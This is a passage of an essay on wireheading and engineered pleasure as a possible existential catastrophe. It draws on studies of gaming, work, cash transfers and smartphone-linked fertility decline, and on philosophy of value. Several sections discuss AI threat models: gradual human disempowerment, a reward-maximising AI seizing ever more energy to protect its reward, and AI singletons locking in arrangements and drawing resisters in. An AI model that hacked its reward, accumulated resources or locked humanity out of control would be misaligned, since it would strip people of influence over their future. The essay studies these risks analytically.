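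Older limits on video games had disappointing results. From 2011, South Korea barred under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 a.m., a rule it later abolished. Changi Lee, Hyunwoo Kim and Ahreum Hong (2017) estimated that the ban gave them about a minute and a half of extra sleep. In 2019 China limited minors to 90 minutes of play on most days. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) examined more than seven billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming had declined. Their data didn't identify players' ages, so a fall among minors could be hidden in the total, but many minors may also have played on adults' accounts.

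Limits that people choose for themselves look more promising. In *Digital Addiction*, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022) gave American adults an app for setting daily limits on their own phone use. Without any other incentive, participants cut their use of the most tempting apps by 22 minutes a day, or about 16 percent. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31 percent of social media use. On that estimate, many people would welcome a limit, though they would choose most of their use anyway.

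Smoking shows that stronger measures can work if they are kept in place. The share of American adults who smoke fell from 42 percent in 1965 to about 11 percent in 2023, although cigarettes stayed legal and nicotine remained just as addictive. Taxes, advertising restrictions, smoke-free workplaces and changing attitudes toward smokers all contributed. The decline took nearly sixty years, which would be far too slow for a pleasure technology that spreads as quickly as an app.

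If Meta's age checks work, its two-hour limit is harder to evade than the Korean rule, because it counts time across accounts that Meta can link to the same person. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data, but a researcher quoted by Bansal and Hendrix expects that the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential. Also, no one can tell from Meta's data alone whether teenagers spend the time they save sleeping or using TikTok.

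## Whether mass withdrawal could ruin a society for good

If the limits fail and mass withdrawal follows, society would lose what the people who withdrew used to do, including producing things, raising children and holding the powerful to account. Nobody has observed withdrawal on that scale. The nearest evidence comes from smaller changes, in which a new pleasure took up a few hours of people's week or extra money let them work less.

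### Games and young men's work

American men in their twenties have worked less since the early 2000s and spent more time on video games. Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2020), in *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, asked whether better games caused any of the decline in work. The difficulty is that a man who loses his job also has more time to play. Aguiar and colleagues used diaries in which Americans recorded how they had spent the previous day. Between 2004–7 and 2014–17, men aged 21 to 30 cut their paid work by 1.8 hours a week, to 36.6, and added 2.7 hours of gaming and other recreational computing. The economists separated cause from effect in three steps:

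1. They compared groups of young men in different states and industries to see how men use extra free time. When total leisure rose by 1 percent, recreational computing rose by about 2.5 percent. They call such an activity a "leisure luxury", because people with more time give it a growing share.
2. They predicted how much computing would have risen if the games had stayed the same. The answer was about 22 percent, but it actually rose by 60 percent. They attributed the other 38 points to better technology.
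3. They estimated that this improvement made young men's free time 2.5 percent more valuable to them, which should affect their willingness to work as much as a 2.5 percent pay cut would. Standard estimates of how people respond to wages turn that into a 2.2 percent fall in hours.

A fall of 2.2 percent is about 50 minutes a week, or nearly half the decline in the diaries. The estimate depends on assumptions about how people value their time, and other plausible assumptions give 1.5 to 5.2 percent. The method does not attribute every fall in men's work to games. When Aguiar and colleagues applied it to the recession of 2007–2010, they attributed only about a tenth of the fall in young men's hours to better games. They also found no reduction in work due to games among men over 30.

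Other economists doubt that games mattered this much. Katharine Abraham and Melissa Kearney (2020) reviewed the explanations for falling American employment and gave most weight to weaker demand for workers, caused especially by Chinese imports and industrial robots. Gray Kimbrough, who studied the same diaries, found little sign that young men were leaving work to play, and thought games had largely replaced other leisure such as television. Aguiar and colleagues tested whether games replace television by looking at days with major sports broadcasts. People watched about 11 minutes more television on those days but played no less, so the two don't seem to be close substitutes from one day to the next. The test leaves open whether a generation that grew up with games watches less television permanently.

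Even if the estimate is right, the effect on the economy was tiny. Men in their twenties do perhaps a tenth of the country's paid work, so a 2.2 percent cut in their hours removes about 0.2 percent of the total. The study also leaves out habit, because the diaries can't show whether playing this year makes someone want to play more the next. It therefore measures how attractive games are but provides little evidence about compulsion.

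The circumstances in which games reduced work fit the social account fairly well. Aguiar and colleagues note that television improved rapidly in the 1970s and 1980s, when demand for workers was also rising, and that better leisure need not reduce employment in such periods. Games, by contrast, improved while wages were growing slowly. People who withdraw from work also need someone else to support them. In an earlier version of the study, Aguiar and colleagues found that young men had become much more likely to live with older relatives, and that their spending depended less on what they earned.

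### Money without work

Cash-transfer trials test the opposite case, in which people need their wages less but nobody offers them a new pleasure. In one of the largest American trials, *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Eva Vivalt and colleagues gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month. Those who received the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the others, and their labour force participation was 2 percentage points lower. They spent more of the freed time on leisure than on anything else. They didn't find clearly better jobs, though some younger recipients may have studied more.

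Studies elsewhere also found small effects. In rural Kenya, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues (2023) studied villages where every adult received about $22.50 a month, in some cases promised for 12 years. Many people moved from wage work to running small businesses, but they didn't work less overall. David Evans and Anna Popova (2017) reviewed cash programmes in poor countries and found that recipients did not spend more on alcohol and tobacco. A lottery prize better resembles money that never has to run out. David Cesarini and colleagues (2017) found that Swedish winners earned only roughly $1,100 a year less for every $100,000 they won.

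These results count against the idea that people work only because they must and that free time alone would lead to mass withdrawal. But $1,000 a month is not enough to live on in most of the United States, and people who expect payments to stop in three years have good reason to keep their jobs. No trial has tested the case that matters most for wireheading, in which people have both a secure income for life and a pleasure much stronger than any on sale. Researchers could learn something about it by recording how much participants in cash trials gamble, play games and take drugs, and whether a few heavy users account for most of the lost work.

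### Fewer children

A population can also shrink because its members have fewer children, even if all of them go to work. Births per 1,000 American women aged 15 to 44 fell 22 percent between 2007 and 2024. In *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, Myers and Hooper (2026) argue that smartphones caused a good part of the early decline. From June 2007 to February 2011, Apple sold the iPhone in the United States only through AT&T, whose network did not reach everywhere. Myers and Hooper compared 914 counties where AT&T covered more than 90 percent of people with 1,399 where it covered less than 10 percent.

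After 2007, births fell further in the counties with coverage. Depending on the statistical method, the difference was 4.5 to 8.0 percent among women aged 15 to 19 and 3.2 to 6.6 percent among those aged 20 to 24, with smaller effects at most older ages. Myers and Hooper calculate that the iPhone explains 33 to 52 percent of the fall in the overall birth rate between 2007 and 2011. They also repeated the analysis for Verizon and Sprint, which had no iPhone. Coverage by these carriers made no difference to births among women under 25 in 2008 and 2009, but births began to fall in their areas too once the carriers sold other smartphones.

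The demographer Jenn Dowd, in *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?*, isn't convinced, because births might have fallen faster in the covered counties even without iPhones. AT&T built its network where customers were rich and close together, so the average covered county was 66 percent urban, compared with 28 percent for the average uncovered one. The recession that began in December 2007 hit urban housing markets especially hard. *My take on that iPhone fertility paper* (2026) adds that fertility fell by 18 percent in large metropolitan counties between 2007 and 2017 but by only 12 percent in rural ones. Myers and Hooper tried to correct for the urban-rural difference by giving more weight to uncovered counties that resembled covered ones, but so few did that the comparison had the statistical strength of only 77 counties.

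The size of the effect is also suspicious. Only about 12 or 13 percent of Americans aged 20 to 24 owned an iPhone in 2011, the end of the period. Myers and Hooper calculate that the phone would have to cut births to women of that age by 14 to 37 percent among couples in which at least one partner had one. Dowd points out that the early iPhone had no app store for its first year, and that Instagram appeared only in October 2010. She suggests checking whether AT&T coverage also predicts home foreclosures. If it does, the method is probably measuring the effects of the recession.

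The recession is a less likely explanation for the fall in births among teenagers, because Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026), in *The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era*, examined 128 countries and found that the decline sped up around 2007 across the rich ones, including Australia, which had no recession. In England and Wales, the annual fall in conceptions among girls under 18 went from 1.3 percent to 8.9 percent. American teenagers spent 68 minutes a day socialising in person in 2003 and 38 in 2019, while their leisure time on computers rose from 22 minutes to 96.

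Hudson and Moscoso Boedo found no such break among women over 25. But they first subtracted each country's overall trend in births, and because women over 25 have most of the babies, this would have largely removed any effect on them. In *Wide and Shallow* (2026), the two economists extend the argument to adults and propose that digital technology favours many shallow relationships over the few deep ones that lead to partnership and children.

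Smartphones probably did reduce teenage births, though their share of the decline is much less certain than the published range suggests. In ProMarket's *America's Most Effective Birth Control Wasn't a Policy. It Was a Phone* (2026), one of the iPhone study's two authors accepts that it shows births changed but not exactly how. Less time with friends, more pornography and better information about contraception could all have contributed. Many people would welcome fewer unintended teenage pregnancies, whatever the cause. The worry for catastrophic risk is that a fairly mild pleasure may lower births among people who are not addicted to it and never withdraw from work.

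### When machines do the work

If AI systems did most of the necessary work, a society could lose its workers and still produce food, electricity and medicine. This removes the most obvious route from mass withdrawal to collapse. It might open another, because people who are no longer needed may also lose their influence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future in this way, without any AI system seizing power. Their argument has six steps:

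1. Economies, governments and cultures now give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems in line partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
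4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company can use its profits to shape the law, for example, and then use the law to increase its profits.
6. People end up unable to command resources or affect decisions, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

The economy shows how much depends on the second step. About 60 percent of American national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Companies serve ordinary people because they have money to spend, which most of them earn by doing work that companies need. If companies no longer needed that work, Kulveit and colleagues expect one of two outcomes. In the milder one, people live comfortably on investments or government payments while they control a shrinking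 share of the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford even necessities.

Mass withdrawal would speed up this process. Pensioners in democracies do no paid work, but governments listen closely to them because they vote. A population absorbed in engineered pleasure would have given up its jobs and might also stop voting, protesting and reading the news. It would then lose its economic and political influence at once, and would be slow to notice. Losing influence could also lead to withdrawal, since people with no useful role have more reason to look for a substitute. This is close to Alexander's theory of dislocation, with AI rather than the free market as the cause.

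One objection is that good AI systems would protect people's influence. If each person had a faithful AI adviser, it could watch the government for them, warn them when a law threatened their interests and tell them how to vote. Even a withdrawn person might then be better represented than most people are today. Kulveit and colleagues answer that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough, because competition would still push companies and states to leave people out. This answer is reasonable if the most powerful systems serve companies and states, but weaker if ordinary people have comparable systems and a legal right to use them. People would have to make that political choice while they still had influence.

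Another objection is that states don't always neglect citizens whose work they don't need. Oil-funded governments are a partial test, since they can support themselves without taxing many workers. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), the political scientist Michael Ross found that since about 1980, dictatorships with a lot of oil have been less likely than others to become democracies. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. The comparison suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive when a state comes to need its workers less. The test is only partial because even oil states need human soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. A government with machines that could do those jobs would be freer to ignore its people than any government in history.

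Critics can also question the last step. People may not object to losing influence while they live well, but they generally do object when they cannot afford food, and they would do so while they still had votes and some property. Kulveit and colleagues reply that trouble in one system weakens the remedies in the others. By the time necessities became scarce, companies might have reshaped the law and the news. The early steps seem likely if AI replaces most work. Extinction would require that nobody stopped the process over what might be decades. Withdrawal makes this more likely because it removes many of the people who would have tried to stop it.

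### Those who resist leave more descendants

An existential catastrophe has to be permanent, and Tomasik gives a reason to expect that mass withdrawal wouldn't be: wireheading is bad for reproduction. An animal more interested in a drug than in food or sex is less likely to pass on its genes, so if the drug is common for long enough, evolution will favour animals that don't find it very rewarding. It would likewise favour people who refused an engineered pleasure and had children while their neighbours didn't.

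*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) makes a broader version of the argument. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, yet hardly anyone does. Human desires evolved in a world without contraception and don't maximise reproduction today. If technology and society stayed as they are now, Bostrom expects people to evolve a direct desire for children, or perhaps an aversion to birth control. Culture could produce this change much sooner than genes could. The Hutterites, a religious community in North America that opposed birth control, averaged about nine children per woman in the mid-twentieth century.

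A worked example shows how quickly a small minority could reverse a population decline. Suppose 95 percent of a population takes up an engineered pleasure and has so few children that its numbers halve each generation. The other 5 percent resist, pass their resistance on to all their children by genes or upbringing, and grow by a fifth each generation. The table gives each group's size as a percentage of the original population.

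| Generation | Users | Resisters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0 | 5.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 47.5 | 6.0 | 53.5 |
| 3 | 11.9 | 8.6 | 20.5 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 12.4 | 15.4 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 31.0 | 31.1 |
| 17 | 0.0 | 110.9 | 110.9 |

The population reaches its lowest point, about 15 percent of its original size, at generation five. By then four in five people are resisters, and the population regains its original size at about generation seventeen, which takes between four and five centuries at 25 to 30 years per generation. Today's world population would fall to around 1.3 billion, roughly the number of people alive in 1850. A society with far fewer specialists might lose skills or cope badly with a war or a pandemic. But if nothing else went wrong, the decline would count as a global catastrophe at most.

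The example doesn't show that the survivors would build a society anyone today would want. Bostrom warns that selection favours whatever reproduces best, which might be joyless work rather than art, friendship or play. People who existed because their ancestors refused pleasure might distrust enjoyment in general, or new ideas. The selection that saves a population from wireheading could therefore lead to the kind of future Bostrom worries about, one with too little enjoyment.

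### What could prevent the recovery

The recovery depends on nearly all the resisters' children resisting too. If a sixth of them take up the pleasure in each generation, the resisters only replace themselves. If a fifth do, their number falls by 4 percent a generation, and by generation seventeen the whole population is down to about 4 percent of its original size and still falling.

Some communities keep most of their children as members. The Amish, who restrict cars, televisions and the internet, grew from about 178,000 people in North America in 2000 to about 401,000 in 2024, according to researchers at Elizabethtown College. Most estimates suggest that at least 85 percent of their children join the church. The Amish also have very large families, so they would still grow if many more left. But such growth may not continue indefinitely, since the Hutterites' birth rate has fallen by around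 half since the 1950s. Genes are a less reliable source of resistance than strict upbringing. They account for only part of the variation in addiction, so resistant parents would tend to have children who were more resistant than average but less resistant than themselves.

Resistance also depends on what other people are doing. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo describe teenagers who each choose between meeting in person and using a phone. Each choice is worth more when more of their friends make it. In an example with the numbers from one of their diagrams, meeting in person is worth 1 when everyone else does it and 0 when nobody does. The phone is worth 1.5 when nobody else uses one and 3.5 when everyone does, minus its price. A typical teenager whose friends all meet in person will switch to the phone only if its price falls below 0.5. Once everyone has switched, the same teenager will go back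 alone only if the price rises above 3.5. A small price increase would therefore not undo the change, even though nobody in the example is addicted. Families who want to resist may need to live near other families who do, as the Amish and Hutterites have found.

Stimuli that improve faster than resistance would have the same effect as losing the children. If each generation's new product captures more than a sixth of the people whose parents resisted the last one, the number of resisters falls. Genetic resistance would usually spread too slowly to keep up, because a human generation takes 25 years or more, while phones went from a novelty to near universal use in rich countries in about half that time. Genetic protection can also be specific to one stimulus. The enzyme variant that protects some people from alcoholism doesn't protect them from gambling machines. A cultural rule can keep up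 better if it covers things that don't exist yet. Amish communities, for example, discuss a new technology before their members may adopt it. Such a rule also delays useful inventions.

Selection also works only if the people who withdraw die and leave room for others. Advanced medicine might keep them alive indefinitely, and machines could go on supplying them with energy and defending their property. The population would then never fall, and the resisters could multiply only in whatever space remained.

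AI systems that fix the arrangement in place are the most serious obstacle to recovery. Bostrom names two things that could stop evolution from changing a society. One is a ban on experiments and reorganisation, which would keep the society static. The other is a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, which could reward some ways of life and penalise others. He proposes a singleton as protection against evolution's bad outcomes, but one that valued human pleasure above all else could use the same powers to bring every resister's children into the arrangement.

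Human institutions have never stayed fixed indefinitely, because rulers die, officials change their minds and copies of the rules acquire errors. AI could remove these sources of change. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values exactly and build institutions that pursue them for millions of years or longer. Digital systems can store many copies of a goal and compare them to correct errors, and they can train their successors without the drift in values that occurs between parents and children. Somebody would first have to gain enough power to impose the arrangement on the whole world, and their systems would have to work as intended. If either condition failed, groups outside the arrangement could still grow.

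Whether mass withdrawal is permanent therefore depends much more on AI than on how strong the pleasure is. Even if a stimulus drew in 95 percent of people, the rest would probably be enough to rebuild society, as long as nobody prevented them. A much weaker pleasure could do permanent harm if AI systems took control of the world's resources while most people weren't paying attention. Whether a stable population of contented people would be a loss is a question of values, which the next section discusses.

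### Have aliens withdrawn?

If wireheading usually ended civilisations, that might explain why astronomers see no sign of others. The Milky Way contains more than a hundred billion stars, many of them billions of years older than the Sun, so a civilisation that spread between stars would have had ample time to reach us. Lem and Stent answered that advanced societies turn to pleasure instead, because exploring space is difficult and risky, as The Conversation notes.

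The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller gave the idea its best-known modern form in a short essay for the website Edge in 2006. He argued that evolution gives animals desires for things that used to go with reproductive success, such as sweet food and attractive mates, rather than a direct desire for reproductive success. In his account, a technological species soon learns to produce the sensations without the reproductive success, which is easier than colonising planets. Miller suggested that aliens may have become addicted to computer games instead.

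Mass withdrawal can explain the galaxy's silence only if almost every group in almost every civilisation withdraws. Suppose the galaxy has produced 1,000 civilisations, and each has only a 1 percent chance of containing a group that resists and goes on to spread visibly. The chance that none of them does is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. For silence to be at least as likely as not, each civilisation's chance would have to be below about 0.07 percent. On Earth, the Amish and many other groups already refuse pleasures that most of their neighbours accept.

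Miller saw this problem and expected some families to reject virtual entertainment and contraception, pass on their self-control and eventually inherit the Earth. But if that happens here, it should have happened on many other planets, and some of those disciplined descendants should have had time to travel to other stars. Defenders of the theory could reply that resisters might also reject spacecraft, much as the Amish reject many modern technologies. All their descendants would then have to keep rejecting spacecraft for millions of years, including those who run short of land.

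Machine wireheading is also a poor explanation for the lack of signs of alien civilizations. Cohen's argument suggests that a capable AI system that only wanted to keep its reward at the maximum would gather ever more energy to protect it, rather than sit still. Tomasik expects almost any AI that plans intelligently and cares about the outside world to spread into space, if only for more computing power and security. A galaxy full of machines protecting their rewards might well show more visible activity than one full of living explorers.

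A worldwide AI system that allowed no exceptions and did not seek to expand could make a civilisation silent. The theory then requires nearly every civilisation to build such a system before any group leaves its home planet, which is a much stronger claim than that intelligent beings enjoy pleasure. A simpler explanation is that humanity is alone in the observable universe. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, found a substantial chance of this after combining the very wide uncertainties about how often life and intelligence arise. The absence of signs of other civilisations is therefore very weak evidence that pleasure destroys them.

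## When engineered pleasure would be a catastrophe

Suppose machines did all the necessary work, nobody was in pain, and a contented population lived that way for millions of years. Whether this would be a catastrophe depends on what makes a future worth having, which the usual definitions of existential catastrophe leave open. Further discoveries about brains or institutions would not settle the question.

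### Definitions that need a theory of value

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for "desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted by Convergence Analysis). In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) includes a lasting dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a form "with little or no value".

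The words "desirable" and "potential" make both definitions depend on a value judgement. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) concludes that potential is best understood as expected value, the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. Defining it as the best future that is still possible doesn't work, because hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship that has a 1 percent chance of falling. A good future remains possible, but the takeover still looks like a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) had already proposed a definition based on expected value in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)* gives their definition of an existential catastrophe as an event that "causes the loss of most expected value".

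Whether wireheading meets this definition depends on how much value the passive future has. Suppose a free and flourishing future is worth 100 and was certain until machines settled everyone into passive contentment. People now have a 1 percent chance of one day recovering their freedom. If the passive future is worth 5, expected value falls to 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95, a loss of about 94 percent. If it is worth 60, expected value falls only to 60.4, which is still a grave loss but leaves most of the value.

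Bostrom says that the concept of existential risk is partly evaluative. He recognises four classes of existential risk and defines two of them, extinction and permanent stagnation, in purely descriptive terms. Wireheading mostly belongs to a third, "flawed realization", in which humanity acquires mature technology but uses it in a way that wastes most of its promise and can't be put right. One of his examples is a future with vast numbers of very happy minds but without some other crucial ingredient. The theories of value differ on whether there is any such ingredient.

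### Five outcomes

Hedonism counts only pleasure and the absence of suffering as good. On desire-satisfaction theories, a life goes well to the extent that a person gets what they want. A third group adds goods such as knowledge, love and achievement, which improve a life even if they bring no extra pleasure. The table applies all three kinds of theory to five worldwide and permanent outcomes. "Hedonium" is hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible and nothing else.

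| Outcome | Hedonism | Desire satisfaction | Knowledge, love and achievement also count |
|---|---|---|---|
| People die out through neglect | Catastrophe if future lives would have been happy | Catastrophe if people wanted humanity to continue | Catastrophe |
| People crave without enjoying | Catastrophe | Depends on which desires count | Catastrophe |
| Machines keep a contented, passive population | Depends on its size | Depends on whether desires from before or after count | Catastrophe |
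| People live active lives at a permanently higher mood | Success | Success if they want it | Success if feelings still respond to events |
| Hedonium replaces people | Best possible outcome | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |

Hedonists disagree about how bad extinction would be. Those who add up the happiness of everyone who will ever live see an enormous loss. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people at a time lived on Earth for another billion years, there would be about 10¹⁶ more lives of normal length. But Greaves points out that the loss is less clear if morality concerns only people who will exist anyway, and that someone who gives suffering far more weight than happiness may not think extinction bad at all. Bostrom would still count premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, because his definition doesn't require the outcome to be bad.

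Craving without enjoyment is a puzzle for desire theories, because the cravers get what they want. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but makes its user wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, which is always available. If satisfying each strong desire makes a life better, the drug improves the user's life. Parfit thought it more plausible to count people's preferences about their lives as a whole, and hardly anyone would prefer a life organised around injections. On this view, satisfying such cravings does not make a life better, unless the stimulus also changes what people want from their lives as a whole.

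Passive contentment raises the same problem of timing. Tomasik models a person's goals as a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 on their own happiness, 0.5 on that of each of two children and a brother, 0.3 on a spouse's and 0.1 on a best friend's. Suppose a machine raises the person's own happiness from 5 to 10, while the happiness of the other five, who miss them, falls from 5 to 2. The person gains 5 but loses 3 × 1.9 = 5.7, so the machine leaves them worse off by their present goals. Once connected, the person might believe that everyone was fine and see nothing wrong. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) describes the worst harms as those that cripple people's potential to live "the sort of life they aspire to". That leaves open whether the aspirations that count are the ones people had before the change or after it.

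Bostrom estimates that minds running on computers throughout the reachable universe could live at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. If people instead lived 10¹⁶ contented lives on one planet, a hedonist who adds up happiness and accepts the estimate should call the outcome a catastrophe, because it forgoes nearly all the pleasure there could have been. A hedonist who cares only about people who will exist anyway can call it a success.

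Hedonium produces the sharpest disagreement. In a future filled with it, nobody discovers anything or loves anyone, and the people whose hopes it frustrated are gone. Yet Greaves accepts that AI replacing humanity need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that many beings with good lives existed afterwards. Even hedonists have a practical reason to hesitate, because they value hedonium only if it is conscious. If its builders had the wrong theory of consciousness, they would have replaced every conscious creature with matter that feels nothing.

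### The experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined neuroscientists who can connect a person's brain to a machine that supplies any experiences they choose, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. The person floats in a tank without knowing it. Every two years they come out briefly to choose the next two years of experiences. Other people can connect too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after them. The argument runs as follows:

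1. If only experiences determine how good a life is for the person living it, almost everyone would be better off connected.
2. Most people would refuse, even when they consider only their own good.
3. The best explanation is that they value something besides experience. Nozick suggested that people want to do things and be a certain kind of person, and that they want contact with reality.
4. What people value on reflection is evidence of what is good for them, so hedonism is probably false.

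Critics have mostly attacked the third step. People may refuse because they distrust the technology, or because of status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever one already has. Felipe De Brigard (2010) tested for status quo bias by asking students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been simulated by a machine and that they could now leave. 87 percent chose to stay connected when told they were prisoners in real life, 46 percent when told nothing about their real life, and 50 percent when told they were rich artists in Monaco.

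If contact with reality mattered most to nearly everyone, far more than half of the participants would have chosen to leave for Monaco. Dan Weijers (2014) found a similar shift. Only 16 percent of his participants would connect to the machine in Nozick's original case. He then described a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine without knowing it, and asked what would be best for this man alone. Participants' own familiar lives were no longer at stake, and 55 percent chose the machine.

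The device itself also puts people off. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 29 percent would enter an experience machine, while 53 percent would take a pill with similar effects. 89 percent would take a pill that improved their general functioning instead of supplying experiences. Much of the reluctance to enter Nozick's machine therefore seems to come from the tank, the wires and the prospect of leaving home.

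The experiments weaken the argument but don't refute it. Over half of De Brigard's participants chose to give up the only life they had known for a reality they knew nothing about, which a pure hedonist would have little reason to do. Those who stayed weren't necessarily hedonists either, since someone may stay out of loyalty to a simulated husband or an unfinished book. The large gap in responses to Hindriks and Douven's two pills also suggests that people accept help with living more readily than a substitute for it. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 13 percent said they would enter the machine and 77 percent said they wouldn't, though years of teaching the example may have influenced their answers.

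Hedonists can also attack the fourth step by arguing that people may value reality only because attending to it has usually brought them pleasure and kept them alive. If so, their preference is a useful habit rather than a guide to what is good. But evolution explains the appeal of pleasure at least as well, so the same reasoning also counts against hedonism. This leaves the modest conclusion that many people care about more than how their lives feel, and that status quo bias only partly explains why.

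### Raising the baseline

David Pearce thinks the choice between ordinary life and a tank leaves out the best option, which is to change the genes that set people's usual mood so that their moods still vary, but around a far higher level. In his 1999 HedWeb essay *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, he complains that any plan to abolish suffering reminds people either of soma, the drug that keeps the citizens of *Brave New World* docile, or of a rat at a lever.

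*Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering* (Pearce, 2026) updates the essay. It carries Pearce's name, but a chat saved on HedWeb shows that Anthropic's model Claude wrote it on request. Its main argument uses the distinction between wanting and liking. The rat at the lever shows what happens when a device drives wanting, whereas raising the hedonic baseline would mean changing the systems behind enjoyment and leaving people's other motives alone.

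The revision also rejects a newer comparison between engineered happiness and reward hacking by AI systems. Unlike the designers of an AI system, evolution had no goal, so an animal's feelings aren't a stand-in for one. They are the animal's own assessment of how things are going, and on this argument improving them doesn't subvert anyone's goal.

Feelings can still be mistaken, although the point about designers is right. A father who felt perfectly calm while his child was missing would be misjudging the situation, whether or not anyone had designed him. The revision partly concedes this by accepting that a genetic change that raised liking and eliminated wanting would be wireheading in the bad sense, because the resulting creature would feel good but have no reason to do anything.

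How engineers raised the baseline would therefore matter a great deal. Suppose a bad day feels like −4, an ordinary day like 0 and a good day like +4. Adding 6 to each gives 2, 6 and 10, so people would still have the same reasons to avoid bad days. Raising only the values below 2 to 2 gives 2, 2 and 4, so a bad day would feel no worse than an ordinary one. The revision often refers to raising the "floor" of experience, which suggests the second method. The original essay's "gradients" of well-being require something closer to the first, and only that version fits the success in all three columns of the table.

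Some people already live near the top of the range of human happiness. In 2019 Abdella Habib and colleagues described a 66-year-old Scottish woman with a rare mutation who had needed no painkillers after a hand operation and had the lowest possible scores on tests of anxiety and depression. She had led an ordinary, active life, so it is possible to be very cheerful and still live normally. She was also forgetful and often failed to notice cuts and burns.

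The revision overstates how near the technology is. It describes patients whose interests broadened after surgeons placed electrodes in a brain region called area 25 to treat depression, but those reports came from small groups without adequate controls. In a trial of 90 patients by Paul Holtzheimer and colleagues (2017), 20 percent of those receiving stimulation there had improved substantially after six months, compared with 17 percent of those with the current off. The genetic route is even further away, since the revision itself attributes differences in well-being to thousands of variants with tiny effects.

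Even so, Pearce's opponents need to explain why today's average mood should be the right one. Bostrom and Ord proposed a way to press this question in *The Reversal Test* (2006). Anyone who thinks it would be bad to raise people's usual mood should also say whether it would be good to lower it. Those who reject both changes believe that natural selection, which did not aim at happiness, happened to produce about the best level, and they should be able to say why. One possible answer is that changing it in either direction carries risks. That is a reason for care and small trials, and it would no longer apply if the trials went well.

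Another answer appeals to love. On the first method above, a widow's worst day still feels like 2, and some people will doubt that she could feel mildly good at her husband's funeral if she had loved him. Pearce can reply that she would still feel far worse than usual and wish him back. The doubt is reasonable, but a world with gentler grief is plainly different in kind from one in which nobody has anyone to lose.

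People can accept Pearce's proposal without accepting his ethics, because the case for a higher baseline requires only the common belief that pointless misery is bad. In the interview *The Hedonistic Imperative*, Joy (2025) describes him as a "lexical negative utilitarian", someone who puts the prevention of suffering before any amount of happiness. Taken strictly, that view seems to favour painless extinction over a future with any suffering.

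### When nothing is left to do

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom supposes that technology has solved every practical problem and asks what would then give life a point. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten begins with what he calls the worst case, in which people who can find nothing else to do live in perfect and varied bliss forever. Bostrom asks readers not to sneer at this. He suggests that engineered bliss might combine the joy of a first child's birth with the excitement of a scientific discovery, unlike existing shabby approximations such as drugs and pornography. Engineers could also add a feeling of deep meaning.

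Those who still think this is cheating have further options, which Alexander arranges from the least strict standard to the strictest:

- Someone who only wants to avoid raw stimulation can spend centuries appreciating art or scientific truths, with a mind improved for the purpose.
- Someone who runs out of great art can still enjoy small repeatable things. The 162,330th cup of tea may be as good as the one a century before.
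- Someone who needs the possibility of failure can play sports or climb Everest, which people already do on foot although a helicopter would be easier.
- Someone who needs to make a difference can help a person who has arranged to be sad unless the climb succeeds.
- Someone who finds that arrangement artificial can keep a religious observance or honour a grandmother's last wish, which no machine can do on their behalf.

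Alexander doubts that all of these would last. If a computer could predict from a person's genes and training exactly how much they will lift, a weightlifting contest would have no suspense. If superintelligent people worked out which religion was true, worship might feel like a routine obligation.

This matters for the table because achievement is one of the goods that separates an active population from a passive one. If machines can do everything better, an active life at a high mood may consist largely of games, and the two outcomes differ less than they first appear to. They still differ, because friends who climb a mountain together know each other and have really climbed it, while a person in a tank lacks both the friendship and the achievement.

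### More than one good thing

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, argues that human values have many parts and that losing a single one could ruin the future. His example is a mind that shares nearly all our values but never gets bored. It might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Yudkowsky thinks such a future would be almost worthless, even though nothing in it would be painful.

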